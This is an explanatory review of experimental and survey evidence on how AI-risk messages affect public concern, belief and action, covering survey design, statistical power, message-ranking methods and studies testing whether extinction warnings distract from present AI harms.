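# Which AI risk messages persuade, backfire or divide people: the experimental evidence

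## How do researchers test whether an AI risk message works?

Academic researchers, polling firms and campaign groups mostly use surveys to study how the public responds to different descriptions of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). They show people a message, for instance that AI could wipe out humanity or that it will take people's jobs, and record what those people then think, support or do. The published results often seem to contradict each other, partly because the studies use different methods. Some ask people which of several messages they like best, while others test whether a message changed anyone's mind, and the same message can do well on one test and badly on the other.

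Messages about extinction reached a wide public in 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a starker case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) offered discussion questions and help for reading groups.

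The statement and the book both concern existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. Other campaigners talk about present harms, which people already face or expect soon, such as job loss, bias or harm to children. Choosing between these subjects is a matter of framing, or which aspect of an issue a message stresses. A campaigner who wants governments to test AI systems before release can argue for the same law by stressing either the risk of extinction or children's safety. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated a classic framing experiment on a subject other than AI. Everyone read a news article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally in an American city. One version described the request, while the other highlighted the group's right to free speech, and the researchers compared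 how the two sets of readers felt about the rally.

### Four things a message can do

A message can "work" in at least four senses. People may find it compelling. They may change a belief, such as how likely they think a catastrophe is. They may come to support a policy. Or they may act, by signing a petition, giving money or contacting a representative, which campaigners call mobilisation. Success in one sense is weak evidence of success in the others.

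Finding a message compelling and changing one's mind often go together, but *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that making people view a message more favourably does not necessarily change their attitudes. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In two pretests, participants rated many short health messages for persuasiveness, and several scored higher than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages by randomly assigning who saw which. All four raised people's intentions to follow health guidance compared with seeing no message, but over three studies none consistently did better than a standard public health message.

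The message with the higher average rating can be the less persuasive one, even if, as defenders of ratings sometimes point out, the people who rate a message highly are also the people whose views shift most. Suppose message A gets an average rating of 70 out of 100 and shifts opinion by 3 points, while message B gets 65 and shifts opinion by 5. Within each audience, the people who gave the highest ratings may also have shifted most, but a campaigner who chose A for its higher rating would still have chosen the less persuasive message. Professional judgement doesn't solve this problem either. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that people who work in political campaigning did no better than laypeople at predicting which of 172 campaign messages would persuade.

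The link between belief and action is weaker still, at least on climate change. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, analysed an experiment that tested eleven ways of strengthening climate beliefs and behaviour on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The correlation between a person's belief in climate change and their pro-environmental action was 0.11, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Across the eleven interventions, the correlation between effects on belief and effects on action was −0.03, so knowing which intervention most strengthened belief gave almost no clue to which most increased action. AI may differ from climate change, but a study that measures only concern about AI gives little reason to expect that a message will lead people to sign petitions or make phone calls.

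Researchers measure "action" in two ways. One is to ask people whether they would do something, such as write to a representative, but ticking a box takes almost no effort and people who tick it may never write. Some researchers therefore offer a real petition or donation and count who signs or gives. Salience is a separate measure of how important people rank an issue among all the issues they care about. Someone can tell an interviewer that AI worries them a great deal while caring far more about rent.

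### Survey experiments

Researchers usually run a survey experiment to test whether a message changes people's answers. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* defines this as an experiment within a survey that randomly assigns respondents to conditions. In a typical AI study, some respondents read a warning, while a control group reads nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics, education and prior worry about AI, so any difference in their answers comes from the message and random noise. If 55% of those who read the warning support a safety law and 50% of the control group do, the treatment effect is five percentage points. In more careful studies, researchers preregister their hypotheses and analysis plan, filing them before collecting data so that they cannot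 later search for a comparison with a favorable result.

The choice of comparison group matters as much as the random draw. In the COVID-19 studies, the same messages looked effective compared with no message but unremarkable compared with standard advice. Other experiments have no neutral group. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, reran one in which some respondents read a favourable description of genetically modified organisms and the rest read an unfavourable one. A gap between the two groups shows that framing matters, but not whether the favourable text raised support, the unfavourable text lowered it, or both. Similarly, a study that compares an extinction message with a jobs message, without a control group, can't show which message changed opinions or in which direction.

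The setting is also artificial. Respondents read the message because it is part of the survey, whereas most people scroll past most messages in daily life. They answer within minutes, usually without hearing the other side's reply. A survey experiment therefore measures a message's immediate effect on people who have read it, which is quite different from a campaign's effect on a whole country.

Sample size is a more common weakness than any of this. Suppose 500 people read a warning, 500 form the control group, and support for a safety law stands near 50% in both. Chance alone will make the two percentages differ a little. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that accident, is

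√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error on the difference, about 6 points. If the study shows a 3-point rise, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 3-point fall to a 9-point rise.

How many people would it take to detect a 3-point effect reliably? Researchers usually ask for 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, four studies out of five would find it statistically significant. The number needed in each group is

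2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.03² ≈ 4,400.

With only 500 people per group, a real 3-point effect would reach significance about one time in six. A result has to exceed 6 points to be significant at that size, so any significant rise would be at least double the true effect. Comparing messages is harder still, because a researcher would need roughly 39,000 people per group to tell a 5-point effect from a 4-point one. When one frame beats another by a point or two in a small study, the ranking is mostly noise.

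Researchers can gain precision without recruiting more people by asking the key question both before and after the message, in both the treated and control groups, and adjusting for each person's first answer. Jordan and colleagues cite an estimate by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston that, for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, this cuts the total sample needed from about 1,000 people to between 200 and 600. Many researchers had avoided the method because they feared that the early question would put people on their guard or make them stick to their first answer. Jordan and colleagues tested this by running six experiments with and without the early question on 13,163 American adults. Asking twice shrank the measured effects slightly but consistently. They still recommend it in most cases because the gain in precision usually outweighs this reduction.

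### Backfire and polarisation

An average can hide people moving in different directions, and on a political subject the obvious way to divide them is by party. A message backfires when it moves its audience away from the view it argues for, compared with a control group. It polarises when it widens the gap between groups. Either can happen without the other, though writers often treat them as the same thing.

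In a hypothetical experiment, 60% of one party and 50% of another support a safety law in the control group. The table shows three possible results among people who read a warning. The last column is calculated for parties of equal size.

| Result | Party A (control: 60%) | Party B (control: 50%) | Gap between parties | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel movement | 65% | 55% | 10 points | +5 |
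| Polarisation without backfire | 68% | 50% | 18 points | +4 |
| Backfire in one party | 65% | 45% | 20 points | 0 |

Parallel movement raises support for the law in both parties and leaves the gap between them unchanged. In the middle row, the gap nearly doubles because support rises in Party A and stays the same in Party B. That result would satisfy a campaigner who cares only about total support, but not one who fears that AI will become a party issue. The message backfires only in the bottom row, where a researcher who reported the average alone would conclude that it had no effect. A message could also backfire in one party and close the gap, for example if support fell from 60% to 55% in Party A and rose from 50% to 55% in Party B.

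Telling these patterns apart takes large samples. If each group of 500 splits evenly between two parties, only 250 people from each party see the message and 250 do not. The margin of error on each party's treatment effect grows to about 9 points, and the margin on the difference between the two parties' effects to about 12. A study this size could not reliably detect the 8-point difference in the middle row, so a small study that finds "no partisan difference" is weak evidence that the parties respond alike.

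By this definition, a message that people mock, resent or call scaremongering has not backfired unless it also moves their views in the opposite direction from the one intended. Suspected cases outside the laboratory are hard to confirm without a comparison group. *Endorsements vs. information*, a study of persuasion during the pandemic, cites a radio programme on American anti-drug advertising in the 1980s. The programme's reporters found no good evidence that the advertisements had changed behaviour, and suggested that the advertisements may have led more teenagers to try drugs by making them seem illicit. Nobody had kept a comparable group of teenagers away from the advertisements, so this remains unconfirmed.

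### MaxDiff rankings

Campaigners with many candidate messages often use maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Respondents see a few messages at a time, pick the most and least compelling, and repeat this with other combinations. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test eighteen AI messages with 1,063 Americans. MaxDiff is efficient because each screen yields several comparisons. If it shows four messages, the two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. The method also avoids a common problem with rating scales, where many people give everything a seven or an eight.

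MaxDiff scores are purely relative. Suppose three messages, each tested against a control group, raise concern about AI by 5, 4 and 3 points. In a MaxDiff exercise, even if respondents' choices tracked the true effects perfectly, the 3-point message would come last, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it fails to persuade. If the effects were instead 0, −1 and −2 points, the ranking would be the same, but the top message would have no effect. Each round produces one "most" vote and one "least" vote, so if the analyst scores a message by subtracting its "least" votes from its "most" votes, the scores over the whole list add up to zero however good or bad the messages are.

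Differences between groups are relative in the same way. If Republicans rank an extinction message last and Democrats rank it third, the message doesn't necessarily move Democrats more, because Republicans may be more responsive to all the messages. A message that a tenth of the audience finds very compelling and everyone else finds silly will also rank low, even though a tenth of the audience might be enough for a petition.

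Researchers can reasonably use MaxDiff to cut a list of eighteen messages to four or five, which they then test against a control group. A low MaxDiff ranking is weak evidence that a message does not work, and no evidence that it does harm.

### Dial tests, focus groups and before-and-after surveys

In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down while they listen to a speech or script, and the organisers watch the average rise and fall from moment to moment. In a focus group, a moderator leads a small number of people through a discussion. Firms often combine the two. The research company Engagious did so with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026 for its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

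These sessions help researchers find out why a message works or fails. Participants explain in their own words how they understood a phrase, which claim they did not believe and what film the message reminded them of. Dial ratings can show organisers the sentence at which the group lost interest. Surveys with fixed answers miss most of this detail, which writers can use immediately to revise a script.

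Dial-test focus groups cannot measure a message's treatment effect. A rising dial shows that a listener approves of what the speaker is saying, but the listener may have agreed with it before the session. The groups are also small, and one confident participant can sway the rest. When the organisers rewrite the script between rounds, as Engagious did, a warmer response in the second round may be due to the new wording, different participants or news from the month between rounds. These sessions are most useful for generating hypotheses to test in an experiment.

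A before-and-after survey asks the same people the same question before and after a message, with no control group, which makes it much weaker than an experiment. Suppose a campaign group surveys people before they see a documentary about AI and again four weeks later, and the share who are very concerned rises from 50% to 58%. During those weeks, an AI accident makes the headlines. If the group had also surveyed people who did not see the film, it might have found a rise from 50% to 55% among them, which would put the film's effect at 3 points rather than 8. Repeating the question within a few minutes removes the influence of news but makes the purpose of the survey obvious. People also drop out, and those who dislike a film are probably less likely to return for the second survey. Jordan and colleagues also questioned respondents twice, to gain precision, but did so inside a randomised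 experiment with a comparison group that went through the same routine.

### Simulated audiences

Some organisations now test messages without human participants. They give a language model a profile, such as a 45-year-old conservative mother in Ohio, and ask it how that person would respond. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how* describes one such service for AI risk messages, with seventeen simulated audiences of policymakers' staff, journalists and members of the public. Its operators present it as a way to screen out bad messages before a real test, and state that it is neither polling nor a focus group.

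Simulations are somewhat useful for forecasting experimental results. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, predict 469 effects from 70 American survey experiments. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that the model was often good at ranking treatments by strength but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. He warns that simulated respondents may be least reliable on emerging issues and fast-moving events, which describes AI risk fairly well.

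Li and Ji had three language models simulate the participants in the climate experiment and compared the results with those of two ordinary statistical regressions. The language models reproduced individual people's answers nearly as well as the regressions did, but their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with a little over 4 for the regressions. Realistic individual answers therefore don't guarantee an accurate estimate of a message's effect. The language models also exaggerated the link between belief and action. In one model the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.11 among the human participants, and it reached 0.75 with a certain style of prompt. A campaigner who relied on such a simulation would overestimate how likely people who agree with a message are to act on it.

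The models in that comparison were small and are now old, and stronger ones may better forecast what people will say. Researchers can use forecasts to choose which messages to test, but even a better forecast is not evidence about how people respond.

### Demand effects and sponsors

In any design that uses real people, respondents may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Psychologists call the resulting distortion a demand effect. AI risk studies seem vulnerable to it, because someone who reads three paragraphs on how AI might kill everyone and is then asked "How worried are you about AI?" can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

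The evidence from online surveys is fairly reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers were looking for. The treatment effects did not change. In some versions they also paid people to answer as the researchers expected, and on average across all the experiments they still detected no difference. They suggest this is because respondents usually see only one version of the text and don't know what the others say, and because no researcher is in the room to give hints. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the evidence from economics and likewise judged that the impact is probably limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

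Researchers still have two reasons to take demand effects seriously. First, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, discusses an objection by the political scientist Gaurav Sood: people who barely read the survey will not notice the hypothesis even when the researcher spells it out. If that is why demand effects look small, the same people will barely read the message either, and the study will understate its effect on an attentive reader. Second, in psychology, *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave the hypothesis away. On average this pushed answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations. That would be roughly ten points on a yes-or-no question near 50%, more than any message effect in the examples above. The results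 varied widely, and in some settings giving the hypothesis away pushed answers in the opposite direction. Ordinary surveys do not announce their hypotheses, so ten points is not a fair estimate for them, but the figure is large enough to justify precautions.

Respondents may say what they think researchers want to hear. To limit this, researchers can hide the AI questions among others, or ask them in a later survey that seems unconnected. They can also tell one group of respondents to expect a rise and another to expect a fall, and see how much this changes the results. Or they can count real signatures or donations, which take more effort or money than a polite answer. The problem is worst where none of these methods is possible, especially in focus groups, where participants face a live moderator and are paid at the end.

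Much of the testing of AI risk messages comes from organisations with a stake in the answer. Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and are open about wanting to mobilise the public. Engagious released its findings without naming a client. An AI company that paid for research on reassuring messages would have the opposite stake. A sponsor's stake doesn't make a finding false, but sponsors can bias a test in several ways that look honest. For example, they can test a polished version of the message they favour against a clumsy version of its rival, or measure the outcome on which their message is likely to do best.

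An organisation can also publish its results selectively. Suppose it tests twenty messages that have no effect, each on 500 people and a control group of the same size. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of them will show a "significant" effect by chance, and that effect will be at least 6 points in one direction or the other. If the organisation publishes only that result, readers will see a large effect that isn't real. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* by obtaining the complete archive of 146 experiments that American campaigns had run on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020. The archive covered 617 advertisements, including those that failed, and more than 500,000 respondents. For a single sponsored test, a reader can ask for the full list of messages, the exact questions, the size of each group and a plan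 filed in advance.

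## Do warnings of extinction raise concern, and do they distract from present harms?

Soon after extinction warnings reached a wide public in 2023, critics objected that they would draw attention away from the harms AI was already causing. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial from June of that year, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The objection is still common. In September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a constant focus on end-of-the-world fantasies had made the situation worse, and the science writer Philip Ball made the same charge in the title of an article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying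 distraction from its real problems* (2026).

Critics who say warnings of extinction distract from present harms reason that people have limited attention, newspapers limited space and legislatures limited time. Because extinction is a more dramatic subject than a biased hiring algorithm, they expect it to take more than its share, and concern about bias, misinformation and job loss to fall. Some add that this suits AI companies, which would rather discuss hypothetical future systems than the faults of the products they sell now.

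According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in psychology, people can only worry so much, so a new threat pushes out old ones. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tested this in the United States, Italy and China, using the COVID-19 pandemic as the new threat. As worry about the virus rose, people paid less attention to climate change, and it came up less in the news and on Twitter, but people did not worry about it less. If the same is true of AI, extinction warnings could draw news coverage away from AI bias without changing people's opinions about it, so a study of opinions can settle only part of the dispute.

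### Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments

The best test of the effect on opinions is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Nobody took part twice.

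Each experiment had four groups. The first read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read five about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different topics without differences in the outlet's tone or politics.

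Respondents then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi, who call this measure capability, later decided that the question combined separate judgments, since a person can think AI capable of something without expecting it to happen. In the second experiment, they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred, both on scales from 1 to 10. In the third, they used all three measures and asked about capability on both the 1-to-5 and 1-to-10 scales.

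The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These are modest shifts, about what would result if one reader in four moved up one point and the rest did not change. On the ten-point scale the rise was 0.31 points, which is smaller relative to the length of the scale, and it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

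The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, enough for three or four to pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the message had no effect, and adjusted p-values are higher to allow for the number of tests. The table gives both for the extinction headlines' effect on ratings of present harms relative to the control group, which is the effect the distraction claim is about.

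| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect (points) | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 | May | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
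| Impact, 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are positive, whereas they should be negative if extinction warnings distracted people from present harms. Only the first effect remains significant after adjustment. Reading about extinction seems either to have barely changed people's views of present harms or to have made people slightly more suspicious of AI in general.

The exception is the May result for impact. The fall of 0.42 points is the largest change in the table and narrowly misses statistical significance. It gives the distraction claim some support, and the effect is plausible, since losing a job may seem a smaller matter to someone who has just read about human extinction, even if it seems no less likely. But the June experiment, which was larger and partly meant as a replication, found a small rise. The 95% interval for that rise, calculated from its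 p-value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. The gap between the two results is wider than chance would usually produce. It might be because half of the May respondents were British, or because each May respondent rated only one present harm, whereas in June everyone rated all of them. The rest of the evidence is against distraction, so the May result is a better reason to repeat the test than to believe the claim.

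### Which risk worried people more?

People in every group in the June experiment, including the control group, thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks, and the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* gave journalists the same message.

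The ratings don't quite show this, because none of the three questions was about how worried people are. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that rating a danger as less likely is different from worrying about it less. Someone might put the chance of widespread job losses at 80% and of extinction at 5%, yet worry more about extinction. The equal impact ratings are also hard to interpret, because the scale stops at 10. People who rate mass unemployment near the top have little room to rate extinction higher, even if they consider it incomparably worse.

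A separate survey suggests that the two kinds of concern go together. Rethink Priorities (2025), a research organisation, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and showed roughly half of them several statements about AI. People who agreed that AI poses a significant danger also tended to agree that its ethical problems, such as biased algorithms and invasions of privacy, deserve attention. This was true even when the ethics statement called for focusing on those problems over more speculative harms, which seems to contradict the warning about danger. When the researchers removed that comparison, agreement with the ethics statement rose, and so did its correlation with the danger statement. Rethink Priorities suspects that most people have a broad tendency to worry about AI, and that it is mainly advocates who treat the risks as competing. A correlation can't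 show that hearing about one risk raises concern about the other, but this one fits poorly with the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide between them.

### Newspapers, funders and legislators

Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence against distraction in individual opinion, but almost no evidence about distraction in institutions. They did not observe editors, funders or legislators. Respondents in these experiments could rate every danger a 10, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story inside, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. Respondents also saw just five headlines on one occasion, far less exposure than months of coverage dominated by one subject. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the wider literature, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the experiments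 weigh against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open what happens to the public agenda, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of extinction warnings, no longer believes that they distract from present harms. In a reply quoted in the same blog post, he called the study a good opportunity to admit that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year before it appeared. He said he saw no sign of distraction in individual opinion or in the coalitions of advocates that influence policy. As an example of the latter, he cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, where he thought people working on AI safety and people working on AI ethics had benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

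*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the institutional version in more detail, as a formal argument. Its main premise is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they lobby for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public debate around the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The conclusion is that such talk therefore distracts from present harms.

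Swoboda and his co-authors found little support for the premise. Investment did soar, but ChatGPT is a better explanation for that than talk of extinction. Executives were already powerful, and those in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Swoboda and his co-authors also doubted that attention to future harms always takes attention from present ones, since a rule meant for present harms may reduce future ones too. They accepted that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias might make developers clean their training data first, which may do nothing to prevent extinction.

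This is reasonable, but it relies on examples from a short period, and nobody knows which bills Newsom would have received if no one had been talking about extinction. The examples are also mixed. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit did emphasise existential risk, which Swoboda and colleagues consider natural for an international meeting on a global problem. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. A stronger test would measure how much coverage, money or legislative time present harms received before and after a surge of extinction news, and compare the change with that for similar subjects the surge did not affect. The pandemic study gives some reason to expect attention to present harms to drop, at least temporarily.

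Readers of the blog post raised two further limits. One noted that the experiments tested whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms, but not whether talk of present harms reduces concern about extinction. That second effect would matter to campaigners who believe extinction is the most important risk. Another reader thought the result might hold only for people with a passing interest in AI, because committed members of each camp often dismiss the other's concerns. Both points seem right, although most of the general public has only a passing interest in AI.

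### Earlier tests with real news items

Before these experiments, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risk, had tried to measure the effects of real media coverage. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the organisation's first study, for which Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 people each, all American or Dutch, in December 2022. Each group read or watched one item. The videos included a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings, a compilation of Elon Musk's warnings and a video by the YouTube star PewDiePie. The articles came from outlets such as Vox, the *Washington Post* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

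Before and after the item, participants listed three events that they thought could cause human extinction in the next century, in order of probability. The Observatory counted a person's awareness as raised if they added AI to the list or moved it up. The share of participants who did so ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item, and averaged 40%. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction within the century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

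The follow-up, Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, showed seven items to 350 Americans in April 2023. An article in *The Economist* raised awareness in 52% of the participants who read it. Items from CNBC and CNN, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, each did so in 48%, and two items from Fox News in about 30%. Average estimates of the probability of extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and average concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

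These effects look much bigger than those Hoes and Gilardi found, and some of the difference may be real, since a full article or video can do more than five headlines. But the design inflates the numbers. Neither study had a control group, and people who have just watched a report about AI wiping out humanity may list AI as a threat because they remember the report, even if they haven't changed their minds. The main measure also counts only increases. If ten people in a group of 50 moved AI up their lists and ten moved it down, the Observatory would report raised awareness in 20% of the group, although on balance nothing had changed. The average probabilities don't have this flaw, so they are more useful.

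The rankings of individual items are even weaker evidence. With 50 people per item, two items have to differ by about 19 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets work better, because more than 80% of participants trusted *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time* to some degree, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. That may be true, but the outlets also ran different stories at different lengths. Commenters on the first study disagreed about why the CNN report did especially well. One credited Hawking's reputation. Another replied that most of the video was an interview with the film-maker James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mainly about Hawking had not done especially well.

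Asking people directly whether their concern has changed produces even more dramatic results. In Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, 100 Americans, including 20 of the researcher's friends and family, each read one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risks and then said whether it had affected their concern. About 79% said they were now more concerned. The study had no control group and the question was leading, so this figure is best read as a measure of how people received the texts.

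### What people name without a prompt

The Observatory's "before" answers are more informative than the changes, because they show how many people mention AI unprompted when they think about extinction. In the first round, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch participants named AI.

Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults nearly the same question for Rethink Priorities and weighted the answers to match the population. They estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, far fewer than would name climate change (58%), nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), or asteroids and other cosmic events (25%).

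These figures are now out of date, at least for the United States. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* puts awareness at 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025, and a 2026 update, *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, puts it at 34%. The latest surveys had only 300 participants each, but the rise from 24% to 34% is larger than the sampling error. The exact level is less certain, because the participants came from Prolific, whose users are more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole. The Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful alone. It suspects that faster progress in AI and heavy media coverage of rogue AI over the summer caused the latest jump, which is plausible but untested.

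Answers differ greatly when the question itself mentions AI. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023, the same month that 12% of the Observatory's participants named AI without prompting. The table lists that 12% alongside several of the poll's results, as Wilson reports them.

| Question (United States, April 2023) | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| List three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years | Names AI | 12% |
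| Which of these five threats is most likely to cause extinction? | AI | 4% |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 10 years? | At least moderately likely | 9% |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 50 years? | At least moderately likely | 22% |

The figures were higher still in a YouGov poll from about the same time, with 17% calling extinction from AI very likely and 27% somewhat likely. Depending on the question, between 4% and 44% of Americans appeared to take the risk seriously in the spring of 2023.

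Part of the explanation is that people can list only a few threats. Someone who believes that AI could well destroy humanity may still list nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic, so the open question misses anyone who ranks AI fourth. Asking for a single threat misses even more people who hold this belief. Extinction messages rank low for a similar reason when they are compared with messages about other harms. The Observatory describes people who name AI as "aware" of the risk, but as one commenter objected, participants may know all about the claim and consider other dangers more likely.

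AI researchers almost certainly know about the debate over extinction, but few name it as their main worry. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam analysed 3,718 of their answers to the question "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use. Yet in an earlier survey cited by Hoes and Gilardi, the median machine learning researcher, when asked directly, put the probability of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can believe in an alarming 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud.

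Listing AI as an option can also lead more people to name it as a threat. Elsey and Moss compared their British results, which came from an open question, with a 2023 YouGov poll that let people choose up to three threats from a list. About 17% chose AI or robots from the list, nearly twice the 9% who named AI unprompted. Climate change went from 58% in the open question down to 38% in the YouGov poll, probably because most people filled in all three blanks but ticked only two boxes. AI rose even though people gave fewer answers. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it and then find it plausible, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on the list makes it a respectable answer.

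Answers to questions about probability are hard to interpret because people will give a number for almost anything. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was around 1%. The Observatory found that many participants gave a probability, sometimes a high one, even if they showed no sign of seeing AI as an existential danger. Some of these numbers are considered judgements and others are guesses by people who had never thought about the matter, and it is hard to tell them apart in a survey.

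This may also explain a contrast that Wilson finds striking. In the 2023 poll, 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, yet 72% worried little or not at all about AI's effects in their daily lives. Wilson argues that at least 22% ought to be worrying a lot. But a person can tick "moderately likely" in a few seconds, not think about it again for months, and so report little daily worry. Campaigners can use prompted answers as a rough guide to how many people would find the warning credible once they heard it, and unprompted answers as a rough guide to how many already have it in mind.

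## How far do arguments for AI risk move people, and what do counterarguments do?

Arguments for AI risk give people reasons to worry, while headlines and news reports mostly just tell them that AI could be dangerous. Reasons might persuade more people, but they also give readers something to disagree with. Researchers have tested arguments ranging from a few lines of text to an hour-long event, on audiences from the general public to professional forecasters. The public usually becomes slightly more worried, and specialists hardly change their views. Most of the tests leave out counterarguments, so they are a poor guide to how persuasive a warning would be in a real debate.

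### Ten short arguments

In 2024 the researcher Katja Grace and the forecaster Nathan Young collected ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence and tested them on the American public. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". Each then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Grace reports the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, on the blog of her research project, AI Impacts, and calls the exercise "small and scrappy".

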